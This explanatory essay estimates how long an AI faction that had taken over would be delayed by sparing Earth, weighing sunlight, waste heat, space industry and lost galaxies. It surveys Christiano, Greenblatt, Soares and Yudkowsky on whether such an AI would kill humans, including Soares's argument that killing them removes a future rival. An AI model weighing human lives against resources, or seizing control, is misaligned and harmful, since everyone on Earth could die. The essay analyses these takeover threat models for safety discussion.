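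A four-day delay is no longer obviously negligible, since Christiano thought a couple of days might matter between rivals. But the faction need not lose all that light. Most of it would miss Earth, and a second set of collectors beyond Earth's orbit could catch it without shading the planet. The unavoidable loss is still worth only 0.02 seconds, although the extra collectors would take material and time to build.

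The open band also has a mechanical problem that the post doesn't mention. Every free orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses Earth's plane twice on each circuit. Ordinary orbiting collectors therefore can't cover the rest of the sphere and also stay out of the band. Hovering collectors could, but they would have to weigh only about 0.78 grams per square metre. Otherwise the builders would need the moving gap, or orbits timed so that no collector crosses the plane in front of Earth. Steering may take little extra effort, because Armstrong and Sandberg already expect collectors to make small course corrections to avoid collisions.

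A real swarm would probably waste far more light than Earth receives. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) considers a swarm whose collectors avoid collisions but often shade one another. With a combined area equal to the sphere's, they would catch only 63 percent of the light. Reducing the leakage to Earth's share would take collectors with more than 21 times the sphere's area (own calculations). Careful arrangement could catch much more light than random orbits, but according to the paper, catching all of it may be impossible. In a leaky swarm, leaving a gap for Earth reduces the light caught by less than the gap's share of the sphere, because collectors moved out of the gap still catch some light elsewhere.

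A forum question, *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, suggests that an AI kind enough to leave Earth alone could instead redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Even if the faction converted sunlight to electricity and back to light, losing two thirds of the energy, the delay would only triple, to 0.06 seconds at a T of one year (own calculation). Either method would need permanent upkeep. *Welfare biology and AI* points out that collectors fail and drift, so a swarm designed to spare Earth would gradually begin to shade it if its owners stopped maintaining the gap.

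### Heat from the swarm

A swarm would also heat Earth with infrared, because nearly all the energy it collects eventually becomes heat that it has to radiate away. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated equally in all directions, the infrared reaching Earth would carry about as much power as sunlight does today. If the swarm also left a gap for sunlight, Earth would receive twice its normal energy and warm by nearly 50°C, before counting any climate feedbacks (own calculation).

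A swarm outside Earth's orbit would be worse, because it would surround the planet with warm surfaces. Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's result that a complete one would heat Earth by 140°C. His compromise is the partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3°C. He adds that Earth would still need some system to control its temperature.

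Limits of this kind cause far longer delays than a gap does. Stopping at 22 percent of Peters's sphere gives up 78 percent of the possible output, or 2.2 doublings. The limit is tighter for a swarm inside Earth's orbit. *Welfare biology and AI* calculates that extra heat equal to 1 percent of Earth's sunlight would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Such a swarm could collect only 4 or 5 percent of the Sun's output if warming is to stay below 3°C, a loss of about four and a half doublings. With T at one year, the two limits cause delays of 2.2 years and about four and a half years (own calculations).

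These delays apply only if the builders do nothing else about the heat. They could place the radiators so that most of the infrared leaves to the north and south of Earth's orbit. They could also put a screen near Earth that reflects infrared and lets visible light pass. A screen ten times the area of Earth's disc, and as heavy per square metre as the mirrors, would add only 3 × 10⁻⁸ to the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, or about a second and a half of delay at a T of one year (own calculation). The screen would also have to let Earth's own heat escape, and whether it could is an open engineering question. Sparing Earth would still cause little delay if one of these methods works. Otherwise, heat would be by far the largest source of that delay once industry has moved into space.

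### When a lost share is a delay

These conversions into time assume that the industry is still growing. The delay equals the missing capacity divided by the rate at which the industry adds capacity. Once collectors capture all the sunlight they can, the industry can't add more solar power to make up for Earth's share, so that loss is permanent.

For sunlight, that loss is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, which is nearly 10,000 times humanity's present energy use but only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky's comparison with income suits an AI that has filled the Solar System and has nowhere else to grow.

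Expansion to other stars would turn the loss back into a delay, though the delay would no longer be 0.02 seconds. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.25 light-years away, so for at least four years after the first probes left, the faction could not replace Earth's sunlight with another star's. During those years it would have slightly less power than it could have had, but sparing Earth would not set it back four years, since it would presumably send the probes anyway. After that, its total power would grow with the volume of space it had reached, which at a constant speed increases as the cube of the time. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but Earth's share of the total would shrink faster than the doubling time grew, so the delay would tend towards zero (own reasoning).

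Another way to measure the loss is by the extra time it would add to a project that needs a fixed amount of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with at most six hours of its output if each probe carried a 30-gram self-replicating machine. Without Earth's share of the sunlight, those six hours would lengthen by about ten millionths of a second. With 500-tonne machines, the launches would take up to 11,400 years, and the extra time would be under three minutes (own calculations).

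Giving up Earth's sunlight may cause no delay until the swarm is nearly complete. Growing from the 18 terawatts that humanity uses now to the Sun's whole output takes about 44 doublings (own calculation). Until the last doubling, more than half of the sphere is empty, and a faction can leave a gap for Earth by putting its collectors elsewhere. Even if the builders made no effort to spare Earth, its sunlight would hardly change for most of the construction period. *Welfare biology and AI* finds a loss of only a few percent by year 28 of a 31-year schedule for dismantling Mercury. If rivals settled their contest before then, a faction that had left a gap would have lost nothing by doing so.

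Much the same is true of most of Earth's matter. Dismantling the planet against its own gravity would take about 2.2 × 10³² joules, equal to the Sun's entire output for a week. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material. On those assumptions, a complete swarm would need about seven months to dismantle Earth (own calculation), so a faction couldn't use most of the planet until its swarm was nearly finished.

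The crust is different because a faction could mine it from the first day, and large-scale mining could be enough to make Earth uninhabitable.

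## The delay when industry has to start on Earth

Every mine, factory and power plant that an AI could inherit is on Earth, so the early growth has to happen here. An industry that doubles at a steady pace takes as long to grow from 20 terawatts (TW) to 40 TW as from half of the Sun's output to all of it, even though the early doubling adds almost nothing to the final total. A faction could therefore lose years by giving up Earth's factories near the start of its growth, whereas it loses only a fraction of a second by giving up Earth's sunlight at the end.

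A faction that has to begin again with only a fraction f of its industry must repeat the doublings that produced the rest:

delay = T × log₂(1/f).

With an eighth of its industry left, it loses three doublings. A faction may instead keep everything it has but double more slowly for a while, perhaps because factories in space are harder to build. If n doublings take a time T′ each, and would otherwise have taken T, then

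delay = n × (T′ − T).

Five doublings that take 18 months each instead of a year cost two and a half years.

### How many doublings fit on Earth

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the world's energy use in 2022 at 1.8 × 10⁵ terawatt-hours, an average of about 20 TW. Reaching the Sun's full output would take about 44 doublings from either that level or the slightly lower figure of 18 TW.

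Heat prevents most of those doublings from taking place on Earth. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If industry releases more heat, the surface warms until the planet radiates the extra amount. The waste-heat limit is the most power that industry can release on Earth before this warming makes the planet uninhabitable. In 1969, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that if energy use kept growing at the same rate, the heat people produce would be comparable to the heat Earth receives from the Sun within two hundred years.

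Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from a simple balance of energy in and energy out. Let q be the waste heat divided by the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Because a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and Earth's average is about 288 degrees above absolute zero,

warming = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1].

Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. The table applies the formula to an industry that grows from 20 TW and releases all its power as new heat (own calculations).

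| Doublings from today | Power released on Earth | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01°C |
| 6 | 1,300 TW | 1% | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 5,100 TW | 4% | 3°C |
| 10 | 20,000 TW | 17% | 11°C |
| 12.6 | 120,000 TW | 100% | 54°C |

These temperatures are too low, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions, the formula gave 0.36°C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The gap is probably larger for the planet as a whole. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this eventually warms Earth by about 3°C. Heat equal to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, so by the same proportion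 it would cause about 1.8°C of warming (own calculation).

That extra heating is roughly as much as greenhouse gases cause now, which Balbi and Lingam put at 2.7 watts per square metre. It would do great harm without making Earth uninhabitable. After eight doublings, the warming with feedbacks would be 7 or 8°C, more than the difference between the last ice age and today, and it would rise further with every doubling. The waste-heat limit is therefore probably between seven and nine doublings from now. Stopping after six would be cautious, and after 12 or 13 nobody could live in the open.

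A fast-growing industry would pass through this range quickly. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing by about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. That is about 14 doublings, so an industry with a T of one year would reach the same point in about 14 years. The oceans would slow the warming only at first. The top 100 metres of water would take about four years to warm by one degree if waste heat were 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, but only two weeks if it were 100 percent (own calculations).

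Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research mention boiling oceans as one way that industrial expansion might kill everyone. Even with waste heat equal to all the sunlight Earth absorbs, boiling the oceans away would take nearly a thousand years (own calculation, ignoring the extra heat that a hotter planet radiates). Crop failure and direct heat would kill people long before that.

### Power sources that add less heat

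The table assumes that all of the industry's energy is new to Earth's surface. This is true of coal, oil, nuclear fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat for each watt it delivers, two at the plant and one where the customer uses the power. Power beamed down from collectors in space adds less heat per watt delivered, because most of the conversion losses happen in space, but each watt delivered still adds at least one watt of heat that Earth would not otherwise receive.

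Solar panels on the ground use light that was coming anyway. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay on computing and heat, call solar and wind power thermodynamically safe for this reason. That is a little too generous, since panels are usually darker than what they cover and so absorb light that Earth would have reflected. If A is the fraction of light that Earth reflects and Aₛ the fraction that a panel reflects, Balbi and Lingam's equations give

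extra heat per watt of light absorbed = (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ).

With A at 0.3 and Aₛ at 0.1, each watt of absorbed light adds 0.22 watts of heat. A 25 percent efficient panel has to absorb four watts of light to deliver one watt of electricity, so it adds 0.9 watts of heat per watt delivered (own calculation). Ground solar with such panels adds far less heat than nuclear power but only slightly less than beamed power. The advantage grows if the panels become more efficient or if builders put them on dark ground, where they may add no heat.

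Land soon limits ground solar. Sunlight at the surface averages about 180 watts per square metre, so panels with 25 percent efficiency covering a tenth of all land would supply about 670 TW, five doublings above present energy use (own calculation). Covering much more land would destroy the forests and farms that the faction meant to spare.

The faction could also make room for more industry by shading the planet. A screen between Earth and the Sun that blocked 10 percent of the light would offset waste heat equal to 10 percent of absorbed sunlight. That would allow industry on Earth to double about three and a half more times. If the screen weighed 10 grams per square metre, it would need at least 130 million tonnes of material (own calculations). Plants would lose a tenth of their light, and regional climates would still change because the screen would cool the whole planet while the factories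 heated particular areas.

### The delay from moving growth into space

Suppose a faction that spares Earth stops expanding there once its waste heat reaches 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. A faction that ignored the heat could keep expanding until its waste heat equalled all of that sunlight, a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. The faction that spares Earth has to make those doublings in space.

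If industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth, and nothing is lost in the move, there is no delay. If it doubles half as fast, T′ is twice T and the delay is 6.6 × T. The table also shows a milder slowdown and a case where the faction has to restart with a tenth of its industry (own calculations).

| Growth in space | Delay in doublings | Delay if T is one year | Delay if T is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
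| Same pace, no loss in the move | 0 | none | none |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer | 0.66 | 8 months | 20 days |
| Same pace, from a tenth of the industry | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |
| Half the pace, no loss in the move | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |

Where there is a delay, it is roughly one to ten billion times as long as the delay from giving up Earth's sunlight at the same T. The delays would be shorter if industry copied itself faster as it grew. Suppose T starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, as in the example based on Forethought's figures. T would be three months by the seventh doubling, and working at half the pace for the next 6.6 doublings would cause a delay of about 14 months (own calculation).

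The advantages of space might make up for its difficulties. Solar panels there get sunlight uninterrupted by night or weather, and at Mercury's distance from the Sun the light is nearly seven times as strong as at Earth's. But a factory in space has no air or water to carry away its heat. Zhu and Zhu note that gigawatts of computing in orbit would need radiators covering several square kilometres. The faction would also be building far from most of its suppliers. Nobody has measured T or T′, so their ratio is a guess.

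The loss from moving industry into space is easier to estimate, because Earth's existing factories don't have to close. They can stay at a constant size, within the heat limit, and send everything they make beyond their own upkeep into space. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 megajoules (MJ), or 630 MJ if launchers are 10 percent efficient. If making the machinery takes another 100 MJ per kilogram, about a seventh of the total energy goes into making it. Industry in space would then grow as if it had started at a seventh of the size of the industry on Earth, a loss of 2.9 doublings (own calculation; the 10 percent and the 100 MJ are assumptions).

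The tonnage to be launched looks manageable. A 1,200 TW industry that used a tenth of its power for launches could send up about 6 billion tonnes a year, around three times the world's present steel output (own calculation). Heat from the launches would count toward the same limit.

A faction that ignored the damage to Earth would still have to move its industry to space later, because after 16 doublings Earth's average surface temperature would be around 260°C, too hot for most electronics. If the later move wasted the same share of energy, it would set that faction back by the same 2.9 doublings. Over the long run the two losses would cancel, and only a difference between growth rates on Earth and in space would cause a delay. But before the later move, once the faction on Earth had grown a hundredfold, it would have about seven times the capacity of the faction that had moved early (own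 calculations, assuming the same growth rate on Earth and in space). It might use that advantage before the gap closed.

### What studies of space industry assume

Sparing Earth from the first day, without using its factories at all, would cause a much longer delay. The faction would have to start with whatever it could land elsewhere, and several studies have tried to estimate how small such a seed could be.

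In 1980 a summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center designed a lunar factory that could copy itself. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes the design as a large plant with warehouses and a central computer. The initial seed would have weighed 100 tonnes, including 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of robots for assembly and repair. The design did not achieve full closure, the ability to make all of its own parts. Computer chips would still come from Earth because making them takes heavy and elaborate equipment.

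Metzger and colleagues argue that a lunar industry can't rely on chips from Earth for long. Chips weigh little, but an industry that grows exponentially needs exponentially more of them, and within a few decades launching them becomes too expensive. Their plan begins with about 7.7 tonnes of machines on the Moon, which run on 64 kilowatts and make 4 kilograms of parts an hour. These machines are too few and too simple to copy themselves, so they build cruder machines that are two and a half times as heavy, because the lunar alloys are poor. Each later generation improves on the one before. The third makes 90 percent of its own electronics, and the sixth makes all of them.

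Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to become self-sufficient after a decade or two, with a new generation of equipment every two years and a total of 12 to 41 tonnes landed from Earth. Landing 12 tonnes results in 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots by then, while landing 41 tonnes results in up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. After that, they expect the industry to triple every year, a doubling time of about seven and a half months (own conversion).

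They call their assessment very rough, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions. Commercial 3D printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms of parts an hour, while the main scenarios need several times that speed. With the slower printers, each generation could take as long as ten years. If solar power is available 40 percent of the time instead of 70 percent, the industry grows less than a tenth as much over the whole programme. The plan also relies on robots that can eventually run a chip factory by themselves, although superintelligent AI would presumably solve that part. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) likewise puts the time needed to establish a self-supporting industry in space at several decades.

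A 64-kilowatt seed needs about 28 doublings to reach the 20 TW that the world uses now (own calculation), which takes nearly 18 years if T is seven and a half months. But these studies kept the seed small because human space agencies have to pay for each launch. A faction that controlled the world's industry could send thousands of times as much and keep making chips on Earth, where chip factories release little heat compared with the limit.

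Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for taking Mercury apart starts with a larger seed, one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They give no mass for the machinery. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk about the work, Armstrong guessed that the whole world could build this seed in about 15 years if it wanted to. Each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors, so the seed adds no collectors for the first five years. In their schedule, half of Mercury's material is usable, and the last of the planet is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the final four years.

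The schedule's five-year processing time is much longer than its doubling time. On the schedule's assumptions, in five years the panels power the launch of enough material for about 670 square kilometres of new collectors, which is more than nine doublings. When the successive batches overlap, growth settles at a doubling about every eight and a half months. If processing took six months instead of five years, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks and the whole job would take between four and five years (own calculations). Armstrong and Sandberg say that the details matter little so long as the collectors supply enough energy to build more collectors. That is true of whether the project is possible, but the details do affect how long a faction would have to wait.

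In their calculation, only energy and processing time limit growth. This assumes that the excavators, refineries and launchers multiply as fast as the collectors and never hold them up. Metzger and colleagues found that such machinery was the slow part.

Heat is another difficulty, as the title of the blog critique *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* suggests. In the schedule, a tenth of the available power lifts material, and the rest goes into processing it or is wasted. If all the rest became heat at Mercury's surface during the last four years, the surface would reach about 13,000°C, more than twice as hot as the Sun's. Even if 99 percent of the heat went elsewhere, the surface would still be hot enough to boil iron (own calculations). The faction would have to do nearly all the processing in orbit, waste much less energy, or work more slowly. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves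 mention worries about cooling the core, and say that collectors become harder to place as the orbits fill up.

Copying in space might also be very slow. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for an interstellar probe that built on NASA's lunar factory. The probe's replicator would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. They treat the design's assumptions as extremely conservative, but Freitas worked through every stage of the copying, unlike most later writers.

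### Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates

In his comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable enough for people to survive would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". He added that the delay depends heavily on how the rapid growth unfolds. If growth were as fast as many at MIRI expect, which he finds implausible, he thought the delay would be hours or days. In a similar guess for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

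Neither shows a calculation, but the slower-growth formula gives the doubling time each delay would imply. The table again assumes that 6.6 doublings must happen in space instead of on Earth (own calculations).

| Delay | T if space is half as fast | T if doublings in space take 10% longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.6 hours | 1.5 days |
| 1 month | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| 1 year | 55 days | 18 months |

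A delay of one month requires an industry that either already doubles within days or works almost as well in space as on Earth. Binder's central estimate is that an automated economy with well-chosen methods would double every four to eight months. If it grew half as fast in space, the delay would be 2 to 4.5 years. A delay of hours would require factories that copy themselves about as fast as microbes do.

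This makes a month look like an optimistic estimate of the delay from preserving Earth, at least for the kind of industry Binder describes. Advanced AI might have much better technology by the time heat became a problem, and a sunshade or a tolerance for more warming would reduce the number of doublings that have to happen off Earth. Both estimates also concern human survival, which doesn't require a healthy planet.

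### Preserving the biosphere, sheltering people and scanning brains

The delays calculated above are for preserving the biosphere, the whole system of living things on Earth's surface. Preserving it requires limiting heat, mining, pollution and land use everywhere. Greenblatt measures the loss in resources instead of time, and estimates that it is probably less than a billionth of everything the AIs will eventually control.

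Shelters would let the faction use Earth as it liked. It could expand at full speed until it had enough spare capacity, build sealed habitats, move people into them and then let the surface heat up. If each person needed 10 kilowatts, mostly to grow food under lamps, eight billion people would need 80 TW, four times the world's present energy use. After six doublings, that would be about 6 percent of the industry's power, and diverting it would delay expansion by 0.09 of a doubling, or 34 days if T is one year. After nine doublings, it would be less than 1 percent, and the delay would be about four days (own calculations, leaving out the materials for the habitats). If the faction had to stop all expansion while it gathered people, the full length of that pause would add to the delay.

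These figures are close to Greenblatt's estimate of a month, so his estimate is plausible for shelters even if industry doubles only once a year. However, the faction could not safely wait for nine doublings, because the surface would already be dangerously hot by then. It might also shelter far fewer than eight billion people. Sheltering a million would take only 0.01 TW and the delay would be negligible, but nearly everyone would die.

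Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies would take the least room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill about 100 terabytes. At the storage density of DNA, copies of everyone alive would weigh about 7 kilograms (own calculation). Greenblatt suggests that this option might take about a trillionth of the AIs' eventual resources, a thousandth of his upper figure for preserving Earth. Most of the delay would come from finding and scanning eight billion people before the surface became too hot for them. Nobody yet knows how to scan a human brain in enough detail. Greenblatt counts a copy made without consent as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection.

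## What a delay costs an AI that has no rival

An AI faction that controls everything has no rival to overtake it, so by delaying it loses only the resources that become unavailable while it waits. Almost nothing in the Solar System would be lost in a month or even several years, but distant galaxies are moving out of reach because the universe is expanding.

### Why lost time loses galaxies

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates how quickly this happens. The space between clusters of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, and more distant galaxies recede faster. Light leaving Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light-years away, and no spacecraft can travel faster than light. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe, which contains about 20 billion galaxies.

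The region shrinks for as long as an AI waits before sending anything out. Its radius falls by about one light-year a year, measured on today's scale. Because the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the fraction lost each year is

3 × (1/16.5 billion),

or about one part in 5.5 billion (own calculation). Ord gives one part in 5 billion, and about three galaxies a year. An AI that falls behind in building factories can still reach any given size later, but it can never recover a galaxy that has passed out of reach.

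Slower probes make little difference to the fraction of the reachable region lost to a delay. At half the speed of light, the region has half the radius, but the radius also shrinks half as fast. Ord finds similar proportional losses at any speed above 2 percent of the speed of light.

He sees no reason to rush. The region would take about 50 million years to lose 1 percent of its volume, and a billion years to lose about 20 percent. A tiny improvement in technology could also make up for a year's wait. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would only have to go about one centimetre per second faster to reach as much of the universe as if it had left a year earlier (own calculation).

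These figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the energy that drives the expansion has a constant density. Ord notes that if the expansion turned out not to accelerate, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and a delay would not put any of them permanently out of reach. If the expansion accelerated faster than the standard model predicts, it could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, which would leave less time and increase the loss from a delay. Current measurements fit the standard model but don't exclude every alternative.

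An older estimate makes delay sound far worse. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars in our supercluster of galaxies. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each able to power computers that simulate 10²⁵ human minds. On those assumptions, each second of delay in colonisation loses about 10²⁹ potential lives. With 10 billion biological humans around each star and no simulations, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

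Yet Bostrom ranked speed below reducing the risk of never colonising space. He calculated that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. That implies a loss of less than one part in a billion of the total per year of delay (own calculation), which is consistent with Ord's figure. The number of lives lost is huge only because the total is huge. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the relative loss is what matters.

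Bostrom considered a different loss, the energy that stars radiate into empty space before anyone arrives to use it. The Sun has fuel for roughly another 5 billion years, so a year of its light is also about one part in 5 billion of what remains. An AI that could use only starlight would therefore lose about twice as much from a delay, at least around stars like the Sun (own calculation). But stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light. Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole releases 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, so an AI that could exploit this would lose little from the wasted starlight.

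### The price of a day, a month and a year

The table converts delays into losses at Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year (own calculations). The last row shows the delay for a faction that must make 6.6 doublings in space at half the pace it could manage on Earth, with T set to one year.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | less than 0.01 |
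| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 6.6 years | 1 in 760 million | 20 |

Christiano's range fits these figures well. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?* he guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. At Ord's rate, an AI would lose those shares by delaying five years and about 44 hours, respectively (own calculation). Christiano's guess of roughly a month's delay falls between the two.

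Greenblatt's figure for keeping people alive, well under one billionth, also holds for any delay of up to a year. Preserving Earth would take longer. In a reply to comments on his notes for Redwood Research, he put that delay at under three years and probably under one, which at Ord's rate would mean a loss of at most 0.6 billionths. The 6.6-year delay would lose 1.3 billionths, slightly more than he allows. He estimates a trillionth for keeping only digital copies of people, but the loss would be higher if scanning eight billion brains held up expansion for more than 44 hours.

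All these conversions assume that sparing Earth postpones every launch by the full delay, which probably overstates the loss. The galaxies about to pass out of reach are all near the edge of the region. An AI could send its first probes to them and leave nearer galaxies for later, and even a somewhat smaller industry might be enough to make those few launches on time.

Once the AI has spread to other stars, supporting humans would take almost none of its resources. Greenblatt notes that giving them a whole star would be a negligible loss compared with the initial delay. Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe between 10²¹ and 10²³, so a month's delay loses at least 17 billion of them (own calculation).

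### An AI that dislikes waiting

So far the AI has been perfectly patient, valuing a galaxy equally whenever it gets one. Suppose instead that it discounts the future at a yearly rate d, so that it cares less about anything that comes later. If a delay of t years postpones everything the AI wants, it multiplies the value of the whole future by e^(−dt). When d × t is small,

loss ≈ d × t.

An AI that discounts at 1 percent a year and is delayed by a month loses 0.01 × 1/12, or about one part in 1,200, of everything it values. That is 50 million times the fraction of galaxies it would lose through the same delay. A delay of 6.6 years would lose it more than 6 percent of everything it values. The table shows how quickly the loss grows (own calculations).

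| Yearly discount rate | Cost of a month | Cost of a year |
|---|---|---|
| None (lost galaxies only) | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion |
| 0.0012% | 1 in a million | 1 in 83,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 1 in 120 | 1 in 10 |

Greenblatt's exception for impatient AIs applies where a month's delay would reduce the value of an outcome by much more than one part in a million. Even an AI at that threshold would be very patient, since it would still value something half as much if it came 58,000 years later. Discounting outweighs the loss of galaxies for any AI whose interest in an outcome halves in less than about 3.5 billion years (own calculations).

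An AI with a discount rate of 1 percent would have almost no interest in other galaxies, since even Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light-years away. It would care about what it could build nearby over the next few centuries. Ord's fraction would not help us predict its choices, and Earth, with its existing factories, would be among the most valuable things it had.

Nobody knows what discount rates AIs would have. Christiano lists high discount rates among the reasons an AI might kill people, and Greenblatt adds that several kinds of preference could have the same effect without looking like impatience. He also thinks impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they would gain less from a slow takeover and be more open to deals from humans. But this wouldn't make an impatient AI that had already taken over any more willing to wait.

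Danger has the same effect as impatience. If an AI ran a 1 percent risk each year of losing everything until its industry had spread beyond Earth, a month's delay would again reduce its expected resources by about one part in 1,200. Soares argues that even an AI with no rival could face such a danger, because humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than guarding against this. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to much less than one in a billion. If he is right, guarding humans would add less to the AI's losses than five years of delay would.

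### Whether an AI would pay so little

Yudkowsky denies that the small size of the sacrifice is any reason to expect an AI to make it. In his essay for MIRI, he calculates that Earth receives the same share of the Sun's output as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could spare $77 for anyone who asked, but he doesn't hand it out. At Ord's rate, a month's delay corresponds to only $2.80 of that fortune (own calculation), and the analogy works equally well for that amount. Yudkowsky argues that rich people spend money on things they want, and that being rich doesn't make them want any particular thing. An AI that did want people to live wouldn't need a whole solar system to keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, before counting the energy lost in growing food.

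He also doubts that people could earn their sunlight by working for the AI. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. It doesn't show that a worker always produces enough to cover the cost of their upkeep. Once cars had replaced horses, feeding a horse was often no longer worthwhile, and owners sent many to slaughter. A superintelligence could probably get more of what it wanted by using Earth's sunlight directly than by using it to support human workers.

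An indifferent AI that took the Sun's energy would gain little by also taking the energy in living things. Soares wrote, from memory and without rechecking, that burning the living matter on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. Even if that were true of the whole planet, all life on Earth would contain only as much energy as the Sun gives out in 0.4 milliseconds (own calculation). Christiano calls the gain a rounding error, but a completely indifferent AI would still take it.

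Christiano disputes that the AI would be completely indifferent. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and honouring gods they don't believe in. He expects AIs' preferences to be similarly messy. But if a faint wish for humans to survive would be enough to save them, as he argues, a faint wish for them to die would be just as decisive.

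Trade could give the AI a reason to spare people even if it had no such wish. The buyers would be someone other than the humans it had defeated, perhaps aliens it met later or people in other possible histories who had kept control of their own AIs. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. An AI might then spare people in case it was in such a simulation. He also mentions evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate with distant strangers because its own choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Soares answered that this idea had looked like nonsense to him whenever he examined it, though he found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens.

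Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. When a commenter asked where the motive would come from, he guessed 60 percent from trade and 40 percent from the AI's own preferences. Another commenter thought the chance of even slight concern was no more than 10 to 15 percent, most of it from trade with aliens. All these estimates are intuitions, and nobody has derived them from a model of how AIs acquire preferences.

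Critics have also objected that an AI that cares slightly about people need not spend even a slight share of its resources on them. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans and a great deal about galaxies might prefer one more galaxy, however many it already had.

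A commenter in the discussion of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars, which the commenter took to mean that the AI would slow its expansion to spare them. But at Ord's rate, each year of delay loses at least 200 billion stars, so this AI would accept a delay of at most about 21 minutes (own calculation). If sparing everyone meant a month's delay, it would kill them, even though it values their lives more than the whole Solar System.

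Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. But he argues that people often care about more than that, since even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He considers this kind of concern natural for an AI too, though not guaranteed.

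This answer makes his position consistent, but it also makes the small loss from delay less conclusive than it first seems. A billionth of the total is small only to an AI whose concern grows with its wealth. An AI that weighs people against galaxies one by one would count the same billionth as about 20 galaxies. Whether training would produce the first kind of AI is a question about psychology, which we can't answer from the size of the fraction.

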